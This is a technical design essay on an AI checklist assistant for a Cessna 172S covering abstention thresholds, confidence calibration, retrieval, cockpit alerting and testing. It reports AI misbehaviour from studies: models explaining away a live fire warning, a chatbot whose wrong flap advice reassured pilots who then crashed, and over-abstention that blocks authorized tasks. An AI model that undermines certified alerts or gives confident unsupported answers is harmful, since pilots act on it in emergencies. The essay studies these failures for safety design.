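
An assistant should fall back on Cessna's own pages, complete and in order, rather than on an operator's one-page checklist, even though the checklist fits on a screen. University of Dubuque's *Cessna 172S Normal and Emergency Checklists* covers an electrical fire in 13 short lines, with one heading for what to do after the fire is out and another for what to do if the flight needs power. Unlike Cessna's text, it puts the extinguisher after the avionics buses and sets the standby battery to "ON" instead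 of "ARM". The heading directly above the power steps mentions only the need for power, because the condition about the fire is two lines higher. The university tells its pilots to use the sheet together with the handbook.

### Coverage and selective risk

An abstention rule's performance has two measures: coverage, the share of questions the assistant answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Here are two illustrative rules applied to the same 1,000 questions.

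| Rule | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 900 | 18 | 90% | 2% |
| Strict | 600 | 3 | 60% | 0.5% |

The choice between the two rules depends on the answers that only the loose rule gives. If the loose rule also gives every answer that the strict rule does, it adds 300 more, of which 15 are wrong. That 5% error rate is ten times the strict rule's. With B = 1 and C = 99, answers that are right 95% of the time are worth giving only if the penalty for silence is more than 4. The loose rule is therefore better when that penalty is 20, and the strict rule is better once a fallback has cut it to 2. Even the strict rule would exceed the diversion adviser's limit of one wrong recommendation in 500, unless crews caught some of the errors.

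A model that is wrong too often has to abstain more to meet a target error rate. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of questions that must go unanswered as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the error rate with no abstention and α is the target error rate. This minimum assumes a perfect confidence score, one that ranks every wrong answer below every right one. One model with 72 billion parameters was wrong 24% of the time when picking out names in text. To reach 10%, it would have to leave at least 15.6% of the inputs unanswered.

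Suppose the assistant in the table would get 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. To reach an error rate of 0.5%, it would have to withhold at least 45 answers. The strict rule withholds 400, about 355 more, mostly because the confidence score ranks right and wrong answers poorly. A better score could let the assistant answer many of those 355 questions without adding risk.

Coverage also depends on what pilots ask. An assistant could answer every question about fuel capacity and none about smoke and still have 90% coverage, so the designer should calculate both numbers separately for emergencies.

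### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest source of a confidence estimate is the model itself, which can give a percentage with its answer, but this percentage tends to be too high. Across the datasets that Kotte tested, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the datasets where they were most often wrong.

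Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Software can group the answers by meaning, so that "master off" and "switch off the master" count as one. Repetition exposes some unreliability. In AeroCopilotBench, Yuan and colleagues ran every task three times with each of 12 models, and 31% of the model-task pairs had both successes and failures. But a model can make the same mistake each time. When qwen3.7-max missed a goal or broke a safety rule in one run, it failed on the same item in at least one of the other two runs 88% of the time. On the ten electrical-fire tasks, nine of the 12 models failed every run, so voting among their runs could not have selected a correct one.

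A third source is the model's internal activity. Zhu and colleagues trained small programs called probes to predict, from the numbers inside a model, whether its answer will be right. The method requires access to those numbers, which companies that sell a model only as an online service generally do not provide.

The fourth signal is whether the retrieved passages are sufficient, which concerns the evidence rather than the model. For an emergency procedure, ordinary software can check that all the required parts were retrieved. This signal is the best of the four for checklists, but it covers only the documents, not the state of the aircraft, such as whether a fire is still burning.

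Adding a check on the passages to a score taken from the model will probably help more than combining several scores that all come from the model. In Kotte's results, a combined score ranked answers only slightly better than single scores did, and it did not increase the number of cases in which the method could guarantee the error target. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for combining signals, arguing in its title that the spread of a model's answers is not enough.

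Training can shift these signals too. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions that included many with no proper answer. When the prompt told the model to abstain where appropriate, it abstained on 59.5% of the questions where it should have, but on only 49.9% after standard training in mathematical reasoning. Without the instruction, the same training raised the rate from 38.7% to 45.2%. A supplier's new version may therefore make an assistant more or less likely to answer, so the designer has to set the threshold again after every change of model.

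### Turning a score into a threshold

The formula for the threshold needs a calibrated probability, meaning that answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Most raw scores are not calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) avoids this requirement by using the score only to rank answers. The designer runs the assistant on a calibration set, which consists of questions with known answers that were not used to build the system. Software then finds the threshold that lets the assistant answer the most questions while keeping an upper limit on its error rate below the target.

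That upper limit has to allow for luck. The simplest version in Kotte's paper is

upper limit = observed error rate + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of answered calibration questions and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With the strict rule's 3 errors in 600 answers and δ at 10%, the limit is 5.5%, eleven times the observed rate. A tighter formula, which takes into account how little the results vary, brings it down to 2.4%. The number of test questions needed to prove a really low error rate is a matter for the test plan.

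These techniques are conformal methods, which use a calibration set to give a guarantee without assuming anything about how the model works. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that most of their uses with language models produce a set of candidate answers that probably contains an acceptable one. A checklist finder could show such a set directly, with one title for a clear request and perhaps three for "burning smell". Three possible answers about restoring power would be much less useful.

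Choosing the loosest threshold that looks acceptable on the calibration set can let through too many wrong answers. With an error target of 1%, each right answer that a looser threshold lets in lowers a running total by 0.01, and each wrong one raises it by 0.99. A threshold passes if the total is at or below a set limit. Because the total falls slowly and jumps at each wrong answer, the loosest threshold that passes may do so only because of a lucky run of right answers. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which an earlier method of this kind misses its target, even though the calibration questions and the later ones come from the same source.

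The proposed remedy is to start from a cautious threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then loosen it by only a few steps, with the number depending on the safety margin. Suppose that at the cautious threshold the assistant answers 60% of questions and gets 0.5% of those answers wrong, the target is 1%, and there are 1,000 calibration questions. One proposed formula then allows the threshold to move past only one more calibration question. The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so one airline's threshold could still miss the target.

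### Why the guarantee weakens in an emergency

All of these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions. This may be roughly true for an office tool, but the calibration set for a pilot's assistant will mostly contain questions that people typed calmly on the ground. A pilot who smells smoke asks different questions and phrases them differently.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in emergencies. Suppose an assistant gets 4 of 990 routine answers wrong and 5 of 10 emergency answers wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.9%, which meets a 1% target even though half of its emergency answers are wrong.

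Calibrating separately on emergencies is sensible but gives a weak guarantee, because examples are scarce. If the assistant answered all 20 simulated emergency questions correctly, Kotte's simplest formula would show only that its error rate is probably below about 27%.

Kotte found that thresholds set on one dataset missed their error target on 14 of 16 transfers to another. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in missed the target on the same 14 at all seven adjustment speeds tested. That method did work when the questions changed gradually, cutting violations from 60% to 4% in one test. But it needs prompt feedback on whether each answer was right, which nobody can give during an electrical fire.

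A score threshold is therefore a reasonable filter for routine questions and a poor one for emergencies.

### How retrieval affects abstention

Fetching documents ought to help a model recognize what it does not know. The evidence is mixed.

Zhu and colleagues studied what happens when a retrieved passage and the model's memory disagree. For each of about 69,000 questions, they had a model answer once from memory and once from a passage, and recorded which answers were right. Their system, SABER, uses probes to estimate the chance that each answer is right. It gives the answer with the higher estimate, or abstains if both estimates are below 0.5. The table compares SABER with the strongest prompt-only method. All the prompt-only methods were also allowed to say "I don't know".

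| Model | SABER: coverage | SABER: selective risk | Best prompt: coverage | Best prompt: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 16.2% | 59.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.5% | 12.9% | 81.6% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.6% | 17.2% | 70.7% | 41.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.0% | 17.0% | 73.0% | 44.8% |

The comparison is clearest for Llama-3.1-8B, because SABER answered more questions and still got fewer wrong. With the other three models, part of the lower risk comes from answering fewer questions. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two at equal coverage, SABER's risk was still 19% to 53% lower than the prompt's, depending on the model.

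These models are small, and the questions deliberately include misleading passages, so the rates do not carry over to a good handbook library. Still, one wrong answer in six to eight is far too many for a cockpit. SABER also answers from the model's memory when it classifies the passage as unreliable and the memory as reliable. A pilot's assistant should not do this, because it could replace Cessna's procedure with one for another aircraft. If the approved passage looks doubtful, the assistant should abstain and show the page.

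Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found that search can make models worse at abstaining, in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They wrote a test of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and gave it to nine models with and without a search tool. With search, the models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The effect on abstention varied widely between models. The small model Hermes3-3B dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, OpenAI's o4-mini dropped only from 52.3% to 49.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved by half a point. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

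Results also differed by type of question. With search, the models abstained correctly on about 60% of questions that nobody can answer yet and 61% of those with a false premise. When the question left out something essential, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", they abstained correctly only 22% of the time. "Can I turn the master switch back on?" belongs to this last group. It doesn't say whether the fire is out, and a model that searches the handbook will find plenty of text about master switches but not that fact.

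The retrieved text strongly affected how often models abstained. The six models that Xie and colleagues examined abstained on only 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when every relevant passage seemed to support some answer, but on 89% to 99% when the passages indicated that the question had no answer. Such indications are rare, including in aircraft handbooks, because people write down what they know. Cessna's procedure requires the pilot to be sure that the fire is out, but the checklist has no line that a search program could retrieve to show that the handbook cannot settle whether it is.

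The operator could add such lines. Xie and colleagues tried this by inserting ten artificial passages per question into the search library, but correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the new passages ranked too low to reach the models. A checklist assistant can avoid that problem. If an operator approves a note such as "No instrument in this aircraft shows whether the fire is out", ordinary software can display it with the procedure every time, whatever the search finds.

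In tests, GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones. An hour of successfully answered questions about fuel and frequencies might therefore make an assistant more likely to guess about the fire. Starting each emergency question with an empty history removes this effect, but the software must then supply the aircraft's identity and confirmed facts again.

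Hardly any of this evidence comes from aviation. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) had people use an assistant to search a flight manual of more than 400 pages, but the manual contained the answers to all nine questions, so the experiment never tested abstention. Models in AeroCopilotBench were told to act instead of asking the captain clarifying questions, so the results are a poor guide to what the same models would do if they were allowed to stop.

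### When the assistant abstains too often

Prompts that encourage abstention help somewhat. In tests by Xie and colleagues, telling six models that abstaining was acceptable raised their average rate of correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Giving examples of good abstentions raised the rate of correct abstention to 63.4%. Some models lost much more accuracy. With the plain instruction, Llama-3.3-70B's rate of correct abstention rose 17 points, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell 5.5 points.

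Blocking rules have a similar drawback. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested software that stops an agent when a requirement is missing, using 144 scenarios and seven model families. It blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, but only 75% to 92% of authorized tasks remained usable. They found that designers can adjust this balance.

Abstaining too often reduces safety, even though each abstention looks cautious. Pilots who often get no answer will stop asking, or will reword the question until they get one. Each rewording gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the threshold for answering. The software should recognize repeated attempts at the same question and offer the fallback instead of testing the threshold again.

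Designers can often reduce abstentions without accepting more risk. The assistant can ask the pilot for a single missing value, or answer only the part of the question that the handbook covers. Designers can also use a log of abstentions to find which supplements and everyday phrases are missing from the library.

The European Cockpit Association warns in Halldale that a system at the edge of its domain may fall silent or invent a solution without telling the user. These are the two ways a decision about abstaining can go wrong, and adjusting the confidence threshold only trades one for the other, because a higher threshold produces more silence and a lower one produces more invention. The confidence score is also least reliable at the edge of the domain, because the calibration questions came from inside it.

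Ordinary software should therefore check the domain before the question reaches the model, and a high score should never override that check. This works well for an aircraft that is not on the list or a weather report that is too old, but less well for a strange question about a familiar aircraft. The checklist finder's design is the safest for such questions, because at worst the pilot gets a real page that does not fit. The wording and timing of the abstention message are part of passing the problem to the pilot.

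### What the assistant can answer while the fire may still be burning

Suppose the pilot of the 172S has completed the first seven steps. The tablet is running on its own battery and has the right handbook, but nobody has confirmed that the fire is out. The assistant can still do a lot.

| The pilot asks | The assistant's response |
|---|---|
| "What were the first steps?" | Shows steps 1 to 7 in full, since they apply while a fire may be burning |
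| "Is the fire out?" | Abstains, because neither its documents nor its data can settle this |
| "Can I open the vents?" | Shows steps 8 and 9 with Cessna's condition, and gives no yes or no |
| "Can I turn the master switch back on?" | Shows steps 10 to 14 with both conditions, and gives no yes or no |
| "The smoke has gone, so which bus is first?" | Treats the fire as unconfirmed and shows the same steps and conditions |
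| "Where's the nearest runway?" | Answers from the tablet's own position and stored airport data, with the date of the data |
| "Can I get there without power?" | Gives the distance, the time of sunset and the last weather report with its age, and leaves the judgment to the pilot |

A higher confidence score would not change any of these responses. If the model is 99.9% sure that steps 10 to 14 match the question about the master switch, it is probably right about the match, but that probability does not cover the wiring behind the panel.

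Once the pilot confirms that the fire is out, the assistant can treat that condition as met. It should record this as the pilot's judgment and still leave open whether the flight needs power. If the pilot restores power and then types "burning smell again", the assistant should discard the confirmation and go straight back to step 1.

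## Passing a problem to the pilot

An assistant that cannot tell whether a fire is out has to leave that judgment to the pilot, who may be busy flying when the question appears. Even a well-founded message can do harm if it arrives during a landing or makes the unsafe answer easier to tap. Aircraft designers worked on much of this problem long before language models existed, and their rules for cockpit alerts are the best place to start.

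### The rules for cockpit alerts

Airliners sort their alerts into three classes under CS 25.1322, a European certification rule, and its US counterpart, FAR 25.1322.

| Class | What the crew must do | Color | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice at once and act at once | Red | Engine fire |
| Caution | Notice at once and act soon afterward | Amber or yellow | Loss of one hydraulic system |
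| Advisory | Be aware, and perhaps act later | Any color except red or green | Minor fault in a backup system |

Warnings take priority over cautions, and cautions over advisories. A warning or caution must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, and the crew can normally silence the sound once they notice it. The rule also requires designers to limit false and unnecessary alerts.

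A system can suppress alerts in critical phases of flight. If a minor fault message appeared at high speed during takeoff, the pilot might brake hard with too little runway left, so the system holds the message until the aircraft is safely climbing.

CS 25.1302 deals with crew error. As EASA summarizes the rule, its first three parts require equipment to be easy enough to use that its design does not cause mistakes. The fourth part requires that the equipment let crews manage the mistakes they will make anyway. It applies to crews acting in good faith and excludes errors of skill in flying by hand. EASA considers this a valid starting point for Level 1 AI. For the 172S, it would mean that a pilot who accidentally taps "fire is out" in turbulence can see the mistake and undo it with one more tap.

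Both rules are for large airplanes and their installed equipment, so they don't apply to a tablet application used in a Cessna, but they are still a good model for designing such an application.

### Staying out of the way of a certified alert

A certified alert comes from sensors and logic developed to a known assurance level, while an assistant's message may come from a document search and a language model. If both use a red banner and a chime, the pilot has no quick way to tell them apart. EASA therefore wants an AI system's feedback to avoid red and to fit in with the aircraft's existing sounds and priorities. It also warns that when several spoken messages overlap, the crew may misunderstand or miss one.

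An assistant that contradicts a certified alert is a worse problem than one that adds noise. In Yuan and colleagues' simulated fires, two models explained away a live fire warning, which could lead a pilot to disbelieve it. An assistant may add information to a certified alert, such as the matching checklist, but the software should block any message that tells the pilot to doubt or ignore the alert.

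The timing of a message is harder to get right. When the hydraulic pumps failed on approach in the LeRAAT test by Schlichting and colleagues, the crew had to deal with a warning, a checklist and an AI message at about the worst time in the flight. A more cautious design would prepare the advice right away but hold it until the crew had silenced the warning and finished any immediate actions.

There is some evidence against waiting. Schlichting and colleagues observed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster, especially in this scenario, where they had to decide quickly whether to continue the approach. But the test was very small, and speed is a poor measure if the advice might be wrong.

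### The dark cockpit

On an Airbus, most lights on the panel above the pilots are off when everything is normal, so any light that is on deserves a look. Designers call this the dark-cockpit principle. It saves attention because pilots can look for exceptions instead of reading every value.

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots. One explained that it makes no difference to him whether the hydraulic pressure is 260 or 280 bar, as long as the needle is in the green range. An assistant that keeps reporting "fuel normal, weather normal" would make pilots attend to normal readings that they could otherwise take in at a glance.

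LeRAAT follows the principle by using three states. In the "armed" state, it only watches for warnings and cautions. When one appears or the pilot makes a request, it becomes "active" and shows guidance. In the "interactive" state, the pilot can ask it questions.

A dark panel is reassuring only about what it monitors, and the 172S assistant cannot monitor smoke or, when the power is off, the aircraft's systems. The screen should therefore distinguish "nothing to report" from "no data". A small gray line such as "Aircraft data lost 14:12. Smoke not monitored" would do this without an audio alert. A similar EASA objective requires that users learn of unsafe operating conditions for the AI system in time to take corrective action.

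### When to speak, wait or ask

How urgent a message is depends on when the pilot will lose an option. Say that fog will probably close the only airport within reach in 30 minutes. The flight there takes 20 minutes, and the pilot needs about three to read the message, decide and turn. That leaves

30 − 20 − 3 = 7 minutes of slack.

The assistant can use some of that slack to wait for a radio call to end, but it should not use all of it, because the fog could arrive early. If the forecast could be wrong by five minutes, only two minutes of slack are safe to use.

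The table below covers messages the pilot has not asked for. The software works down from the top and applies the first row that fits. "Strong" evidence means the answer has passed its source checks and the threshold for abstaining.

| Flight phase and workload | Time left to act | Evidence | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff, final approach or landing | Any | Any | Stays silent, then checks whether the message still matters |
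| Any other phase | Seconds | Any | Stays silent and leaves it to certified alerts and memory items |
| Busy with a radio call, a checklist or an emergency | Minutes | Strong | Shows one line of text, and speaks at the next pause or before the slack runs out |
| Busy | Minutes | Weak | Waits for a pause, then asks one question if the pilot can settle the point |
| Calm | Minutes | Strong | Speaks once and leaves the text on the screen |
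| Calm | Minutes | Weak | Asks one question, or shows what information is missing |
| Any other phase | An hour or more | Strong | Shows a small mark without a sound |
| Any other phase | An hour or more | Weak | Shows nothing and keeps checking |

When the pilot asks something, the assistant should answer or abstain right away in any phase, since the pilot has chosen the moment.

The assistant should ask a question only if the pilot can answer it and the answer will change what the assistant shows next. "Is the fire out?" meets both conditions. "Are you experiencing an electrical problem?" fails the second if the assistant would show the same checklist either way.

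The assistant also needs a way to estimate the pilot's workload. EASA suggests detecting time-critical situations from the phase of flight, how fast the user is operating the system, or stress in the voice. The phase of flight is the most dependable of these on a tablet, which can work it out from its own speed and position. Voice stress seems a poor basis for withholding a message, because people differ and cockpits are loud. A safer rule is to treat the pilot as busy while an emergency checklist is open.

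The pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed worried about "clumsy automation", which reduces work when there is little to do and adds to it when there is a lot. One described alerts that the crew sets up for a planned mission and that someone has to keep dismissing once the mission changes and they no longer fit. A diversion is such a change, so when the pilot picks a new destination, the assistant should drop every pending message about the old one.

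### How pilots respond to a machine's advice

Cockpit experiments showed automation bias decades before chatbots. In a 1992 NASA simulator study, Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave professional crews an engine emergency with conflicting signs. Some crews used a paper checklist, while others used an electronic one that automatically sensed the aircraft's state and pointed to the less damaged engine. About 75% of the crews with the electronic checklist shut that engine down, compared with 25% of those with paper, and they discussed less before doing so.

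In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots sometimes remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown them. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The false memories are worrying in the case of the electrical fire, because a pilot who reads that the fire is probably out may later sincerely but wrongly remember seeing the smoke clear.

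The most relevant recent experiment, *A Pilot Study* (Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, 2025), tested an assistant much like the current ones in this field. In a simulator, 23 volunteer pilots flew a Beech G36, a single-engine airplane, from the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado. The aircraft was fully loaded and the temperature was 39°C, to match the conditions of real accidents. One group had a chatbot, Claude 3 Opus, with a searchable library of aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport information. The other group had LISA, a system that compares the state of the flight with past accidents and gives short alerts without being asked.

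| Test | What the pilot had to do | Success with the chatbot | Success with LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial engine failure | Notice 2,500 rpm where 2,650 to 2,700 is normal, and reject the takeoff | 0% | 80% |
| Healthy engine, dangerous runway | Climb to 14,500 feet, in up to two attempts | 36% | 100% |

By the second test, nine of the 11 pilots in the chatbot group had stopped using it. The other two asked it about flaps. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but in these conditions the G36 needed them up. The chatbot gave the answer for training aircraft, which the pilots already half believed, and both crashed. Arnold and colleagues write that a pilot "who had doubts had them put to rest" by the model.

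These two crashes are the clearest known illustration of the danger for a pilot's assistant, but there are only two of them. The percentages imply that seven pilots in the group crashed, five of them without consulting the chatbot. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show how much the chatbot changed the overall result.

LISA's advantage is also hard to interpret. It received live flight data, its makers built it from accident reports, and the tests recreated accidents. It might do much worse on a problem unlike any in those reports. The pilots' comments do support keeping messages short, because many in the other group were frustrated by how much the chatbot wrote.

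A fair objection to the first row of the decision table is that it would have silenced LISA during the takeoff roll, when low engine power matters most. But comparing engine speed with a fixed limit doesn't require a language model, and a function that can prompt a pilot to reject a takeoff should be certified as an alert. The warnings about the runway and the flaps could come before the aircraft starts to roll, when the pilot has time to read them.

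These experiments can't show whether a citation or a confidence figure would have prevented the two pilots' mistake, because none of them varied either one. The pilots in the interviews wanted to know why a system recommends something, especially when they would have done something else. The flap answer matched what the two pilots expected, so they had little reason to ask why. If a handbook page opened automatically beside any answer about a control setting, pilots would at least have the correct flap position in front of them. A trial could compare this with a link the pilot has to tap.

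### What a message should contain

A useful message has five parts: what the assistant knows, what it does not know, the source, the decision the pilot has to make, and the time available. A message about fog at the destination might read:

> Visibility at the destination is half a mile, below your minimum, according to the 14:05 airport report. There is no forecast of when it will clear. Do you want to continue or divert? You need to decide by 14:25 to reach the alternate with reserve fuel.

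That takes about ten seconds to read. Ordinary software can fill in every value, and the last sentence saves the pilot a calculation.

EASA asks for explanations like this from systems at Level 1B and above, including the diversion adviser. A Level 1A checklist finder only has to follow existing rules for displays. Issue 02 lists five attributes of a good explanation.

**Understandability** means that the pilot reads the message correctly and can act on it. "Half a mile" is easier to understand than the raw code "1/2SM FG".

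**Relevance** means that the explanation helps the pilot judge whether the advice is appropriate. EASA says the explanation could include details such as the goal, the circumstances the system considered and the sources it used. In EASA's example, two pilots get their weather from different places and need to know which source each is using. Similarly, an adviser that recommends a distant airport should show that it preferred a longer runway, because the pilot of a 172S may not need one.

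The **level of abstraction** is the amount of detail. Novices may need more and experts less, and anyone in a hurry needs a short version. EASA would let users adjust the level where the system allows customization. A fixed short form is probably better for emergencies, because a pilot who chose "detailed" in calm conditions will not want that setting then.

**Timeliness** covers when the explanation appears. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when time is critical, and wants more detail to be available on request. The fog message can therefore hide its fuel calculation until the pilot taps for it. Some explanation belongs in training, before the flight. EASA also wants that training to cover what to do when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its domain.

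Issue 02 gives the least guidance on **validity**. It requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid but does not suggest how. This gap matters for language models because a model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. The designer can avoid the problem by building explanations only from stored passages and calculated values.

Issue 02 also has objectives for speech, written for Level 2 systems but useful at lower levels too. The system should speak when the pilot's hands are busy and use the screen when the pilot is busy listening. It should take turns in conversation and interrupt only for something more important. All three pilots who tried LeRAAT wanted voice instead of typing. In the 172S, though, the intercom stops working when the aircraft loses power, and unless the headset connects directly to the tablet, the pilot may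 not hear the tablet over the engine. The system therefore has to be usable with large text alone.

EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, keep explainability and human oversight as key elements, according to Halldale. Designers working from the objectives in Issue 02 should compare them with the final rules.

### Asking whether the fire is out

The pilot of the 172S has done steps 1 to 7, marked them on the tablet, and now asks about the master switch. This is the right moment for the assistant to ask its question, because asking earlier would have interrupted the steps that put the fire out.

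| Part of the message | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Known | "Fire checklist complete." | "Steps 1 to 7 marked done at 14:12." |
| Not known | "Fire appears to be out (92% confidence)." | "This tablet cannot detect smoke, heat or smell." |
| Source | None | Cessna's condition for restoring power, word for word, with "Handbook page 3-12" |
| Decision | "Restore power now?" Buttons: "Yes" and "Dismiss" | "Is the fire out?" Buttons: "No", "Not sure" and "Sure" |
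| Time | "Reply within 30 seconds." | "Nearest runway 14 miles, about 7 minutes at this speed." |

The poor version confirms what the pilot hopes is true, which was also the worst feature of the flap answer. The 92% could only be a score for matching text. The question also combines three decisions, so one tap on "Yes" answers whether the fire is out, whether the flight needs power, and whether to restore it now. The countdown adds time pressure that nothing in the handbook justifies.

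In the good version, the question would be at the top of the screen in the largest type. If the pilot answered "No" or "Not sure", or didn't reply, the assistant would go back to the steps for a fire that may still be burning. "Sure" would lead only to a second question, about whether the flight needs electrical power to reach a suitable place to land, and the assistant would never display "You can restore power."

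The handbook requires the pilot to be sure the fire is out, which takes more than one sign, so the assistant should ask for that judgment and list smoke, heat and smell only as reminders. If it asked "Do you still smell smoke?" instead, either answer could mislead, because a smell can linger in a closed cabin after the fire is out, and people stop noticing a smell they have been breathing for several minutes.

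### When the handover fails

A message that comes too late can be worse than none. If the fog warning arrives after the seven minutes of slack have run out, the pilot may turn toward an airport that will probably close before the plane arrives. The software should recalculate the slack just before it displays a message and withdraw any option that has expired. It should then show the next best option, with a short note that the first has expired.

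Pilots learn to ignore alerts that come too often. Suppose a problem occurs once in 1,000 flight hours, and an assistant catches 95% of real cases but raises a false alarm once in 50 hours. Over 1,000 hours, the pilot sees an average of 20 false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so about one alert in 22 is real. Cutting false alarms to one in 500 hours raises that to about one in three. Reducing false alarms can often help more than catching the last 5% of real cases, because an alert doesn't help a pilot who dismisses it by reflex.

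A message such as "Low confidence, pilot decision required" gives the pilot responsibility for a problem without its context. The pilot then has to find out what the question was, which document the assistant checked and what was missing, although the software already had this information. In its September paper for aviation authorities, EASA makes the general point that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human role has to be clear and workable. Who is accountable after the problem is passed on is a matter for the operator's procedures.

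The pilot also loses context when relying on the assistant to remember something. EASA expects some users to forget to look up information because they believe the AI "has it covered". If the assistant holds back a message during an approach, the pilot doesn't know it exists. After a go-around, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away, the assistant should show held messages as a short list, with the most urgent first.

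The hardest case is a single pilot with no attention to spare. On an airline flight, the pilot monitoring can read a message while the other pilot flies. The 172S pilot may be hand-flying in cloud, holding a fire extinguisher, with the main screens dark. Clearer wording will not help if the pilot cannot look at the message. People under this kind of stress can also fixate on one course of action and stop considering others, which EASA calls cognitive tunnelling.

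The design therefore has to be safe when nobody responds. The question about the fire stays on the screen without repeating, and the power steps stay behind it until the pilot replies. A pilot who never looks at the tablet has the same memory items and paper handbook as one flying without an assistant.

### When somebody on the ground can help

An airline crew can also pass a problem to a dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground, or to maintenance control, whose engineers know the fleet's faults. Both are useful when the crew has at least ten minutes or so to spare, the radio or data link works, and the missing information is on the ground.

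A dispatcher can compare weather over a whole region, find out whether an airport has staff and fuel, and check the diversion adviser's list against current data. Maintenance control can look up an aircraft's history. If an engineer knows that yesterday's crew pulled a breaker after smelling something burning, the engineer can tell today's crew to leave it alone. Today's crew couldn't learn about that incident from the handbook.

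Neither can tell whether the fire is out. They have the same data as the assistant or less, and calling them takes time the crew may need for landing. During a fire, the crew should contact them only after taking the immediate steps and turning toward an airport.

The assistant can save time by drafting the message with the aircraft's position, fuel, failed equipment, steps completed and the exact question. The crew should approve the message before it is sent. A message sent automatically might prompt a call from the ground during the approach, or report that a fire is out before anyone on board has said so.

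A private pilot in a 172S usually has neither service. The closest equivalent is air traffic control, which can give headings to an airport, clear other traffic and alert the fire crew. With the radios off, the pilot would have to call by mobile phone, so the assistant should store the number for the nearest control facility on the tablet and show it next to the nearest runway.

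## Testing the assistant before crews rely on it

Pilots use the library, the checks, the abstention rule and the screen messages together, so a team has to test them together as well as separately. It makes sense to start with automated tests that can run thousands of times and finish with those that need an aircraft. A desk test can reveal in minutes that the assistant picks the wrong handbook, a fault that could otherwise waste a day in a simulator with a hired crew.

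| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Document questions | Whether the assistant finds the right text for the right aircraft | Whether pilots would ask that question or use the answer well |
| Unanswerable questions | Whether it abstains, and for the right reason | How often such questions come up in flight |
| Whole procedures in software | Whether the steps stay complete, in order and safe as the situation changes | How people react to the advice |
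| Simulator trials with crews | Whether crews do better with the assistant, including when it is wrong | Rare errors, because a trial has only a few dozen crews |
| Flight trials, or use in parallel with normal practice | Whether it copes with real noise, glare, data links and questions | How it performs in real emergencies, which hardly ever happen |

### Questions with and without an answer

Each document question needs a right answer, a page that supports it and an aircraft it applies to. The most useful questions come in pairs that differ in one detail. A tester might ask how to restore power in 172S10700 and then ask the same question about a 172P. An assistant that always gives the G1000 answer would get the 172P question wrong, but it would pass a test that used only G1000 aircraft.

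A tester can easily make an answerable question unanswerable by removing page 3-12 from the library, blanking the serial number, withdrawing the pilot's confirmation that the fire is out, or making the weather report three hours old. The assistant should then abstain and identify the missing or outdated information as the reason. Each question is asked in both forms, so an assistant that always abstains fails half of them. The test should also include a few questions, such as "Is the fire out?", that no library can answer.

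Pilots who had no part in building the assistant should word the test questions, and some of them should do it under time pressure. The team also needs a set of questions that the assistant's designers never see while they tune it. If the designers fix an error that this set revealed, its questions have become part of the design work, and the next test needs new ones.

High scores on aviation knowledge questions are a poor substitute for these tests. Yuan and colleagues gave six models 1,200 multiple-choice questions and also tested how well they carried out emergency procedures. The models answered 74.4% to 89.2% of the questions correctly but completed only 12.3% to 58.9% of the procedures. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B answered about as many questions correctly as deepseek-v4-pro, yet completed fewer than half as many procedures.

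### How many questions are enough

Suppose an assistant answers n independent questions without an error. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If the assistant makes no errors on 300 questions, its true error rate could still be 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 questions without an error.

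A good assistant can easily fail a test that requires a perfect score. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 5,000 has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 questions. A longer test that allows a few errors is more likely to pass such an assistant and no more likely to pass a bad one.
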